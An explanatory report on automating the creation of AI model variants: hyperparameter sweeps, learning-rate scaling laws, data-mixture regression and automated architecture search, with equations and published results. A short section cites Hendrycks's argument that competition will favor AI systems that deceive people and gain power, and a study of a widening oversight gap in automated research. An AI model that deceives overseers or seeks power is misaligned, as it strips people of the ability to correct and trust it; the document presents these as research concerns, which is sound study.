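# How Far the Creation of New Model Variants Is Automated in Frontier AI Development

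## What a model variant is and how one is produced

Automating model development means using software, including AI systems, to make the choices that produce new AI models. A language model consists of a network design and millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts text well. For every model a developer releases, it trains many others as experiments, most of them small. Engineers still choose by hand much of what differs between experiments. Search programs make some of these choices, and AI agents that write and run training code have recently begun to make others.

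A *model variant* is a model whose weights differ from those of every earlier model because a person or a program changed its recipe. The *recipe* is the full set of choices that determines a training run: the architecture (the network's design), the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the schedule, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the code. When a developer combines existing models into a new one, the instructions for combining them are its recipe. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights, but they count as one variant. Researchers often repeat runs to average out chance differences, which is one reason a count of training runs overstates the number of variants.

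Changing the scaffold does not produce a variant either. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and a better one can improve results considerably. The Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve a scaffold for programming work. Over 100 rounds, the model analyzed failures, edited the scaffold's code and tested the result, and performance on the company's own evaluations rose by 30%, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). This did not produce a new variant because it did not change the model's weights.

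### From small tests to a released model

Leading AI companies keep most details of how they train their models private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a modern training pipeline. It describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its data and code along with its models. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), so they are small next to the strongest commercial systems. The training stages are broadly those that larger developers describe, though the research group Epoch AI warns in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that real training is far messier than the usual split into two phases suggests.

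Work begins with proxy runs, which are small training runs that use little compute and help predict whether a change will improve a large model. The Olmo team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, to decide how much of each to use. These models were about a thousandth of the size of the larger final model. The usual measure for such a run is *validation loss*, the model's prediction error on text held out from training. Models this small answer many math and coding questions no better than chance, so counting correct answers is almost no help in comparing mixtures. The Olmo team instead used a measure closely related to validation loss, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which begins to change well before the model starts getting questions right.

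Proxy runs also help developers choose *hyperparameters*, the settings they fix before training, such as the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). In a *sweep*, software repeats a training job many times, varying one or more hyperparameters within ranges a person chose.

Developers test changes that look promising in proxy runs on progressively larger models. The Olmo team ran small experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters and worked out its recipe on models of up to 7 billion before applying it to the 32-billion model. MiniMax tested part of the design of its 229.9-billion-parameter M2 model on models of 17.8 billion. Dividing parts of the network into 128 small specialized blocks instead of 32 larger ones raised the score on a set of math problems from 19.6 to 24.1.

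Small tests can also mislead. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another, and an earlier MiniMax model used a form of it that takes less compute than full attention. During development, models with this form appeared to match full attention on standard benchmarks. At larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, and MiniMax went back to full attention for M2.

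The large pretraining run comes next. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained to predict 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and a further 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected higher-quality text and one on long documents. Building the base model used over 90% of the project's computing power, and few developers could repeat such a large run for every idea. During the run, the training software regularly saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the current weights. Engineers restart from a checkpoint after a crash, test it to see how training is going, or use it as the starting point for something else.

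Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For a math problem, the score may depend only on whether the final answer is right. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so they ran each step several times with different settings. For the first round of fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours.

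Developers can make many variants from one base model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, for example, is the starting point for a "Think" line that reasons at length before it answers, an "Instruct" line for conversation, and an "RL-Zero" line that skips fine-tuning on examples and goes straight to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with their knowledge, could follow these changes step by step because the Allen Institute had released intermediate checkpoints.

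*Merging* combines the weights of two or more trained models into a new model, usually without further training. Developers often merge models after post-training, but they also do it at other stages. For example, the Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter model in two parallel runs during the stage that uses higher-quality text, then merged the results.

The last kind of variant is a smaller or compressed release. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes how developers of Apertus, another open model family, used both. They computed the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter teacher once, stored them, and reused them for every combination of student and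 number format. After that, making each further model took comparatively little computation.

Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, and cost roughly $2.75 million in rented computing. That figure covers using a recipe the team already had. It excludes most of the experiments that went into finding the recipe, and most variants come from those experiments.

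### The six steps behind a variant

Each stage of the pipeline repeats the same six steps: propose a change, implement it, launch a run, evaluate the result, keep or discard the change, and scale it up or release the model. Epoch AI also divides AI research into six kinds of work (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate), but its categories describe how researchers spend their time, while the steps here follow a single change from idea to release. A person, a search algorithm or a research agent (an AI model with tools that can edit code, launch training runs, read the results and choose what to try next) can carry out each step, and all three may contribute to one variant.

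A new learning-rate schedule makes a good example, because there are documented cases of each kind. The learning rate is the number that scales every update of the weights. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, training can fail altogether. Developers therefore vary it during the run according to a schedule, which Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, write as

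s(t) = α · φ(t/T)

where s(t) is the learning rate at step t, T is the total number of steps, α is the peak rate and φ is the shape of the curve. Most shapes have a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and then a decay back toward a small value. In the popular cosine schedule, the decay follows half a wave of the cosine function.

People still set most learning-rate schedules for large runs. *SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of models with billions of parameters choose the schedule by hand before training begins, usually a cosine schedule or one that holds the rate steady for a long stretch before lowering it. For example, Olmo 3's developers picked a cosine schedule for the 7-billion-parameter model, then stretched the second half of the schedule so that the run would cover the whole dataset once. They cut it short for the 32-billion-parameter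 model. In such work, a researcher writes the change into a configuration file, starts the job, watches the loss curve and decides whether to use the schedule again on a bigger model.

Naganuma and colleagues, at the research institute Mila and Google DeepMind, automated the middle of the cycle with a search algorithm. They defined eight families of schedule shapes, including curves that bend through two movable points. For a language model of 8 million parameters, a program drew about 600 shapes at random from each family, paired every shape with 16 peak rates, and trained each pair from five random starts. It scored each schedule by the median, across the five starts, of the lowest training loss reached, then retrained the best 50 a hundred times each to rank them more reliably. The language-model experiments took more than a million training runs. The best shapes all had a warmup and a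 gradual decay. The commonly used families were not optimal, but the peak rate mattered far more than the shape.

Each shape in that search was a *machine-proposed change*, meaning one chosen by software rather than specified by a person. However, the program could only propose shapes from families that people had written. The search also did not reach the last step, because the researchers had picked tiny models so that they could do so many runs. Shang and colleagues got a little closer to that step. They trained a controller on models of 60 million parameters to adjust the learning rate during a run, then used it without retraining on models of up to 1 billion parameters, where it still beat the fixed schedules.

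An agent has fewer limits on what it can propose. In autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the file that contains the training program. The agent can change anything in the file, including the schedule. Each new version trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and is scored by a form of validation loss, according to *Large Discovery Models* (2026). Older automated methods tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try (Fortune, 2026).

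An AI agent has already changed a learning-rate schedule in a public contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 successive records up to March 2026, four of them credited to an AI agent. One of the four is credited jointly to a human and Station, an agent from the company Dualverse AI. Station raised the minimum learning rate and had the model train on short texts at first. Under the contest's rules, a change was kept only if it beat the record time. METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agent or how many attempts had failed first. It also cautions that gains on such a small model may vanish in a large one, though some do carry over. Muon, an optimizer that a human contributor introduced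 in the same contest, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Why the degree of automation matters

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since its records began in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown. The company says that people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up or deploy a system. But if variants are produced faster than people can design or inspect them, people shape the resulting models mainly through the test they use to choose which variants to keep. A flaw that the test misses can then pass into the next round, much as MiniMax's early benchmarks missed the flaws in its less compute-intensive attention method.

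In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety puts a more sweeping version of this concern in evolutionary terms. He explains that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI development can meet all three. Even a model that starts from random weights resembles earlier ones in some ways, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks concludes that competition between companies and between militaries will favor AI systems that deceive people and gain power, and that people will lose influence over later systems if AIs run their development.

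The three conditions fit a training pipeline well, but they don't establish the conclusion on their own. A developer who selects variants with a chosen test is more like a breeder than a wild environment, so harmful traits should spread only where the test rewards or overlooks them. Hendrycks points out that this could happen if people adopt a system that only appears useful as readily as one that is useful.

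*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers can widen the gap because they produce more experiments, code and decisions to review, and because people who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation could also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs, software can do part of the checking, and researchers with less routine coding to do could spend more time on review. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect will be larger, and they recommend that companies start collecting the data needed to find out.

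## Automated search over hyperparameters and data mixtures

Software was choosing training settings long before AI agents could edit training code. In a grid search, the simplest method, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program trains a model on every combination. In a random search, the person gives only a range for each hyperparameter and the program draws values from it, so no person specifies the combinations. Random search is often hard to beat, and researchers still use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

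Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. After a few runs, the program fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts the validation loss of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An *acquisition function* then scores untried settings by how useful a run there would be. A common choice, which *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) describes, is expected improvement:

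EI(x) = E[max(0, L_best − L(x))]

Here x is a combination of settings, L_best is the lowest loss so far, L(x) is the loss at x, and E is the average over the surrogate's uncertainty. The score is high where the surrogate predicts a low loss, or where its prediction is uncertain enough that a very low loss is possible. The program trains a model with the highest-scoring settings, refits the surrogate with the new result, and repeats.

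*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for problems with fewer than 20 continuous settings. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) reports that standard versions do about as well as random search when there are many more settings. The method is also slow when runs are long, because each choice depends on runs that have already finished.

Successive halving saves compute by ending bad runs early. The program trains many configurations for a short time, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats this until one is left. The original version dropped half at each stage, while Li and colleagues suggest keeping a third or a quarter. In one of their examples, the search tunes a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It starts with 81 configurations, keeps a third at each stage, and measures training in passes through the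 training data.

| Stage | Models in training | Units each has reached by the end | New units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

The total is 297 units if each surviving run resumes from its checkpoint, or 405 if every stage starts from scratch. Training all 81 configurations in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 22 times the total when runs resume.

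The saving depends on early results predicting later ones. The first stage eliminates any configuration that learns slowly early on, even if it would have ended up best. Hyperband, the method Li and colleagues propose, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, from 81 configurations that start with one unit each to 5 configurations that all train in full. On three image datasets it was more than 20 times faster than random search, although on one of them a Bayesian method with early stopping did better. Hyperband draws its configurations at random, without using earlier results, so *DEHB* (2021) combines it with an evolutionary algorithm.

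*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) describes a method that changes hyperparameters while models train. A group of models starts training in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and the program compares their scores at intervals. A model that is doing badly copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, and the program randomly perturbs the copied hyperparameters before training continues. The search takes no longer than a single training run and produces a schedule of hyperparameters that no person wrote. On a machine translation task, these schedules matched or beat ones that people had tuned heavily. The method also meets Hendrycks's three conditions for natural selection, since the models vary, inherit weights and hyperparameters, and spread according to their scores.

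Population-based training favors the hyperparameter changes that improve a model's score soonest. Lowering the learning rate usually improves the score right away, but good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of the run. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that the original method can therefore perform worse than such a schedule.

### Calculating a large model's settings from small runs

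Even the 297-unit search above uses as much compute as 3.7 full-length runs. That is little compute for a small network, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls traditional hyperparameter search infeasible for large language models. Developers instead search on small models and use the results to calculate the settings for the large one. They cannot copy the settings directly because the best values change with the size of the model and the length of training.

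Maximal update parametrization, or μP, rescales a network so that a learning rate found on a narrow model also works on a wide one. A network's width, d, is roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so equally large changes to its weights can produce a larger change in its output. μP compensates by shrinking both the initial weights and their updates as the width grows. For the main weight matrices, the rules are

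variance of initial weights ∝ 1/d

learning rate = η_base × d_base/d

where η_base is the best learning rate found on a small model of width d_base. A model eight times as wide therefore uses an eighth of the learning rate for these matrices. The scaling keeps the size of updates relative to the weights roughly constant, and researchers have tested it on standard language models of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

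In the original experiments, researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, but warns that batch size and training duration are not guaranteed to transfer.

The South Korean internet company Kakao used μP for a much larger model, with 155 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized blocks. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested the transfer by trying nine learning rates on a small model and on versions two, four and eight times as wide. With μP, the same learning rate was best at every width, whereas without it the best value shifted.

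Kakao needed a second step for training length, because the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. The team trained a 10.8-billion-parameter model, a quarter as wide as the final one, in five runs of about 500 billion tokens. At intervals of 10 billion tokens, it fitted a parabola to the validation loss L as a function of the learning rate η:

L(η) = a(log η)² + b log η + c

The lowest point of the parabola, log η* = −b/2a, is the estimated best learning rate for that amount of training. The team then fitted a straight line through the later estimates,

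log η* = β log B + γ

where B is the number of training tokens and β and γ are fitted constants. Extending the line to 10 trillion tokens gave a learning rate of 0.000385. The full run took about 98 times as much compute as the five small runs together, and its loss fell without spikes. That is good evidence that the learning rate was safe, but it doesn't show that it was the best one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that checking this at full scale was unaffordable, and their line reaches 20 times past the longest small run.

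Other developers skip the rescaling and fit an equation for the best learning rate directly. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with seven learning rates. They arrived at

η* = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under this law, doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%.

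They then compared the law with μP transfer on models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the law did better on both. After a final training stage, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 42.2% with μP. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures need μP less because they normalize some values inside attention. When the team left this normalization out of its calculations, the instability that μP was meant to prevent came back.

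This result seriously challenges μP but isn't conclusive. Zhou and colleagues used a different optimizer from Kakao's, and their largest model was less than a tenth the size of Kakao's. Kakao's method also combines the two approaches, using μP for width and a fitted law for training length.

Several recent model reports describe fitted laws. Alibaba's Qwen team used them to predict the learning rate and batch size of each model in its 2025 family, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). SK Telecom, another South Korean company, took its formulas from a law that other researchers had published. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives them as

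learning rate = 1.1576 · C^(−0.1529)

batch size = 0.0694 · C^(0.3644)

where C is the total training compute. These gave a learning rate of 0.0002147 and a batch of about 54 million tokens. The team set the learning rate to 0.00021, very close to the prediction. It raised the batch to 64 million tokens, and later to about 75 million, to make better use of its processors. DeepSeek's V4 models fit the same general pattern. The larger one had a lower peak learning rate (0.00020 against 0.00027) and a larger batch, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports, though these values alone do not show whether a formula or a person chose them.

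Published scaling laws for hyperparameters differ considerably. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) lists estimates in which the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.82. With ten times as much data, the best batch size would be 2.1 to 6.6 times as large. Some of the differences depend on what researchers hold fixed. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the best learning rate falls with more data if the batch size stays the same, but rises if the batch size is tuned too.

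A hyperparameter scaling law can also fail when the architecture changes. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model that activates 1/64 of its experts. The best learning rate and batch size differed even though both used the same number of parameters per token and the same amount of data.

In 2026, the Qwen team had to refit the law it used to predict the best training settings, because a new architecture and optimizer had shifted them. The new law predicted a batch of 25.2 million tokens, twice the old value. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that, in a test on a 10.8-billion-parameter model, the larger batch lowered the training loss by 0.0072, while a batch of 37.7 million tokens was slightly worse.

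### Choosing a data mixture by regression

Developers use small runs in much the same way to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. DoReMi, an early method, adjusts the proportions while a small model trains and then uses the resulting mixture for the large one, as *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains. The later RegMix method uses many small models, each trained on a fixed mixture. In its main experiment, researchers trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 kinds of text, then fitted a regression that predicted a model's score from its mixture. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this approach assumes a mixture that does relatively well on a small model will also do relatively well on a large one.

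Olmo 3's 30-million-parameter proxy runs were part of a refined version of this method, which Chen, Murray and colleagues describe in *Olmix* (2026). Their study covers 52 test tasks, and a model's error on a task is higher the less probability it gives to the correct answers. For each task i, a program fits an equation that predicts the error from the mixture p:

f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i · p)

Here p is the list of proportions, one for each of m kinds of text, or domains. The number c_i and the list of weights A_i come from fitting the equation to the small runs. The program then looks for the mixture that minimizes

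(1/n) Σ f_i(p) + λ · KL(p‖p₀), subject to p_j ≤ k · N_j/R for every domain j

The first term is the average predicted error over the n tasks. The second, with strength λ, penalizes mixtures far from p₀, the proportions in which the text is naturally available. The condition on the right limits repetition. In it, N_j is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the number of tokens in the planned run, and k is the maximum number of times the model may train on the same text. Without this limit, the program might return a mixture with 40% code when code makes up 5% of the available text, and the model would train on the same code eight times.

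Without the penalty, the program found mixtures with lower predicted error, but 1-billion-parameter models trained on them did worse. The mixture with the lowest predicted error ranked first partly because of errors in the predictions.

Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m domains, or 75 runs for 24 domains. Developers keep adding and revising datasets, so the team also tested a way to recalculate only the proportions that a change affects. Over five updates ending with 64 domains, this method achieved 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything, with 74% fewer runs. Almost all of the small runs used mixtures that no person specified.

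Very small models, however, don't reliably predict which data mixtures will work best for larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that 30-million-parameter models' rankings of mixtures had a correlation of 0.90 with those of 1-billion-parameter models, compared with only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds that tiny models tend to be inaccurate when developers care about harder skills such as math and coding. Many developers with enough compute run their tests on mid-sized models instead.

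The settings of the small runs can also change which data looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on two versions of a web dataset, one with more of its duplicates removed. The original version produced the better model at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did so at a slightly higher one. AI companies often have one team choose the data and another tune the training settings afterward, so if the first team compares datasets at a single learning rate, it may reject one that would have produced the better model after tuning.

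Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for how one training step changes the validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. When the learning rate η is tiny, the first term dominates. It measures how much training on the dataset improves predictions on the validation text. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets. The team therefore suggests running these comparisons at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. At that rate, the small model's rankings of 23 datasets and filtering methods correlated above 0.95 with those from tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The team tested no larger models, so the experiments don't show whether the fix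 works for the largest ones.

### Ranges, metrics and budgets

People still decide what these programs may vary. A person using Hyperband must supply the range of each hyperparameter, the maximum training per configuration and the fraction of configurations to drop. Kakao's team left batch size and the number of layers out of its search, and the Olmo team had to define the domains before a program could mix them. The counting rule determines whether a sweep of 81 random configurations counts as 81 machine-designed variants or as one experiment designed by a person.

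The budget limits how many configurations a program can try and how large the test models can be. The metric matters just as much, because the program will keep whichever configurations score well on it. When the Qwen team enlarged a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, the loss kept falling, but accuracy on benchmarks leveled off. A search based only on loss would have kept enlarging the table.

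Benchmarks can miss problems too. The Qwen team tried to reduce memory traffic by having each block of the network read only two of the four streams of information that pass between layers. Loss and benchmark scores barely changed during pretraining, but the model became clearly worse after post-training, and the team dropped the idea.

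## Automated architecture search

Hyperparameter search keeps the network's design fixed, while neural architecture search also lets software choose the design, such as what each layer computes and how wide it is. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) defines such a search by three parts. The search space is the set of designs a program may choose from, the search method determines which ones it tries, and an evaluation metric scores them. Training every candidate at full size would take far too much compute, so the score is usually an estimate that takes little compute, such as the validation loss of a small proxy run.

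Many early searches were for image classifier designs. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used reinforcement learning. A controller network wrote a description of a design, a program trained that design, and the design's accuracy served as the controller's reward. Esteban Real and colleagues instead used evolution, making random changes to the better designs in a population and discarding the oldest. Both methods trained each candidate separately, whereas weight sharing trains one large network in which each candidate is a different path. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) point out that all of these methods search a space that people fixed in advance.

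None of them displaced the transformer, the hand-designed network behind most language models. Cost is one reason. Researchers could afford to train and test many small image classifiers, but Bercovich and colleagues call doing the same with language models prohibitive. The transformer is also stable to train and easy to enlarge because it is a stack of identical layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that the software for running competing architectures is less mature, which puts them at a disadvantage.

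Some researchers still try to build language models from basic operations, as in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026). However, several of the searches behind released models start from a trained transformer and make it more efficient to run.

### Puzzle

Puzzle, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, replaces parts of a trained "parent" model with more efficient ones. NVIDIA applied it to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

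For attention, the program could keep the original, use one of three versions that store less information about earlier tokens, replace it with a linear layer, or remove it. For the feed-forward part, it could keep the original, use one of six narrower versions, replace it with a linear layer, or remove it. That makes 6 × 9 = 54 options per layer and, across 80 layers, 54^80 (about 10^138) possible models.

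The first step is to train the replacements. Each one receives the same input as the part it would replace and learns to reproduce that part's output. The loss is

loss = MSE(o_p, o_c) / MSE(o_p, 0)

where o_p is the parent's output, o_c is the replacement's output and MSE is the mean squared difference. A perfect copy has a loss of 0, and a replacement that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. The replacements don't depend on one another, so they can train in parallel, and a billion tokens of text is enough.

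Training the attention and feed-forward replacements separately saves more work. With 20 options for each part and 80 layers, this takes (20 + 20) × 80 = 3,200 training jobs, instead of the 20 × 20 × 80 = 32,000 needed to train every pair.

Next, the program scores each replacement by putting it into the otherwise unchanged parent and measuring how much the model's predictions change. It also measures the replacement's speed and memory use on the chip that will run the model. Counting arithmetic operations is a poor substitute for these measurements, because a replacement that needs fewer operations can run more slowly.

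The last choice is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited space. Let x_ij be 1 if layer i uses option j, and 0 otherwise. An integer-programming solver, which finds the best combination of whole-number choices under given limits, then minimizes

Σ_i Σ_j d_ij x_ij

subject to

Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every layer i

Σ_i Σ_j (w_ij + b · k_ij) x_ij ≤ maximum memory

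b · s / (Σ_i Σ_j t_ij x_ij) ≥ minimum tokens per second

Here d_ij is the change in predictions that the option causes, w_ij is the memory for its weights, and k_ij is the memory the option needs to store earlier tokens for one text. The chip processes b texts of s tokens at once. The first condition makes the solver pick exactly one option per layer. A further condition can cap the total time, where t_ij is the time the option takes. The solver finds good solutions within seconds, so developers can rerun it for a different chip or speed limit without retraining the replacements.

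Adding up the scores assumes that each replacement does the same damage in combination with others as it does alone. In practice, each replacement was trained on the parent's internal signals but receives different ones in the new model, so errors can build up. NVIDIA therefore trains the assembled model to imitate the whole parent, using at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the parent's original training. This step raised the MMLU score of the new model, Nemotron-51B, from 78.39 to 80.20, compared with 81.66 for the parent. The finished model processes 2.17 times as many tokens per second as the parent and keeps 98.4% of its accuracy across benchmarks.

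People wrote the list of options and set the speed constraint, and the solver selected what to put in each of the 80 layers. Its selections made the released model irregular, with attention or feed-forward parts shrunk or missing in many layers.

NVIDIA later adapted the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 88-billion-parameter model. In the parent, 18 attention layers could use the whole text. The program limited eight of them to the most recent 8,192 tokens and removed a quarter of the experts. Throughput rose by 63% on long texts and 22% on short ones, and after further training the average accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the parent's.

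The speed constraint in that search applied to tokens per second, but users care about how quickly they get an answer. At the medium reasoning setting, the new model wrote 57% more tokens per answer than its parent. On long texts, it therefore completed only about 3% more requests in the same time.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a newer search that reduced a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion. A small network called a router picks how many experts to keep in each of 40 layers and how wide to make them. During the search, each layer runs as a weighted blend of all its candidate sizes. The router trains together with the model's weights to minimize

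difference from the parent's predictions + λ · budget penalty

The penalty is zero when the model is within 5% of its target size, and otherwise equals the relative error. Because the layers train together, the search can account for how they interact, which Puzzle cannot do because it adds up separate scores.

The router converged on a design within the first 8 billion tokens of a 120-billion-token training job, which took 128 graphics processors about 64 hours. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.58 to 54.74, measured before further training to recover accuracy. People had set the 24-gigabyte memory limit and the number of experts each token uses.

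### Searches for cheaper attention

Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The summary loses some details, so many developers build hybrids that keep full attention in a few layers.

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, used a search program to choose which layers should keep full attention. They started from a trained Qwen2.5 model, froze its feed-forward weights, and added a linear-attention path beside each full-attention layer. They trained this combined network on randomly chosen paths, then ran the program to find the best placement. The result outperformed the usual even spacing of full-attention layers. The best placement depended on the test, and the layers that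 mattered most for MMLU were not necessarily the ones that mattered for finding information in a text.

In the middle part of the work, people compared existing forms of linear attention, picked one called Gated DeltaNet, and designed an improved version, JetBlock. The last step was a small, routine grid search over the dimensions of the attention layers. JetBlock raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 56.3, and the grid search raised it to 58.1. The grid search also improved math performance more than JetBlock did.

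The finished 2-billion-parameter model generates text up to 53.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base when the text is 256,000 tokens long. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that designs found by converting a trained model may not be the best for training from scratch.

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, did train its candidate architectures. According to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company scored them on more than 50 internal evaluations and ran each one on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor. It dropped those that were too slow or used too much memory, then ranked the rest by how far they improved the trade-off between quality, speed and memory.

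The search repeatedly produced a simple design in which most layers use short convolutions, which combine each token with the few before it, and a minority use attention (6 of 16 layers in the three smallest models). Adding linear attention didn't improve quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. The released models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as other models of similar size.

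STAR, an earlier Liquid AI system, used evolutionary search and estimates that took little compute. Quality was estimated from perplexity, a measure based on validation loss, and efficiency from the memory needed to store earlier tokens. Neither estimate reliably predicted scores on real tasks or performance on real devices. Liquid AI found that replacing these estimates with direct measurements mattered far more than the choice of search method. Direct measurement is much easier with small models, and the largest in this Liquid AI family has 8.3 billion parameters.

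### Language models that propose designs

A language model can write the code for a new kind of layer, so it doesn't need a list of options to choose from. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* with ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better forms of linear attention. One agent proposed a design and wrote its code, drawing on earlier results and a database built from about 100 papers. Other agents trained the model, fixed bugs and analyzed the results. The designs had to beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention model.

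| Model size | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 experiments | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 beat the human designs |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | all 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

The best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet over 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, averaged 0.34 points more. Xu and colleagues also derived general rules from patterns in the successful designs and applied them to three other model families. All three improved, one by 2.05 points.

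These gains are small, and the system had used eight of the 14 tests to guide its search. On the other six, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points.

The tests may also be too noisy to rank designs this close together. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in this comparison. In the Jet-Nemotron experiments, it outperformed DeltaNet in all four groups of tasks, scoring 55.6 against 48.9 on MMLU. The two setups differ, but the reversal suggests that a one-point lead is weak evidence of a better design.

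The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory, yet the comparison gave every design the same number of training tokens. None of the baselines was a full-attention transformer, so the results don't show that the system improved on the design that most developers use.

Another weakness is the score that guided the search:

fitness = (1/3) · [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

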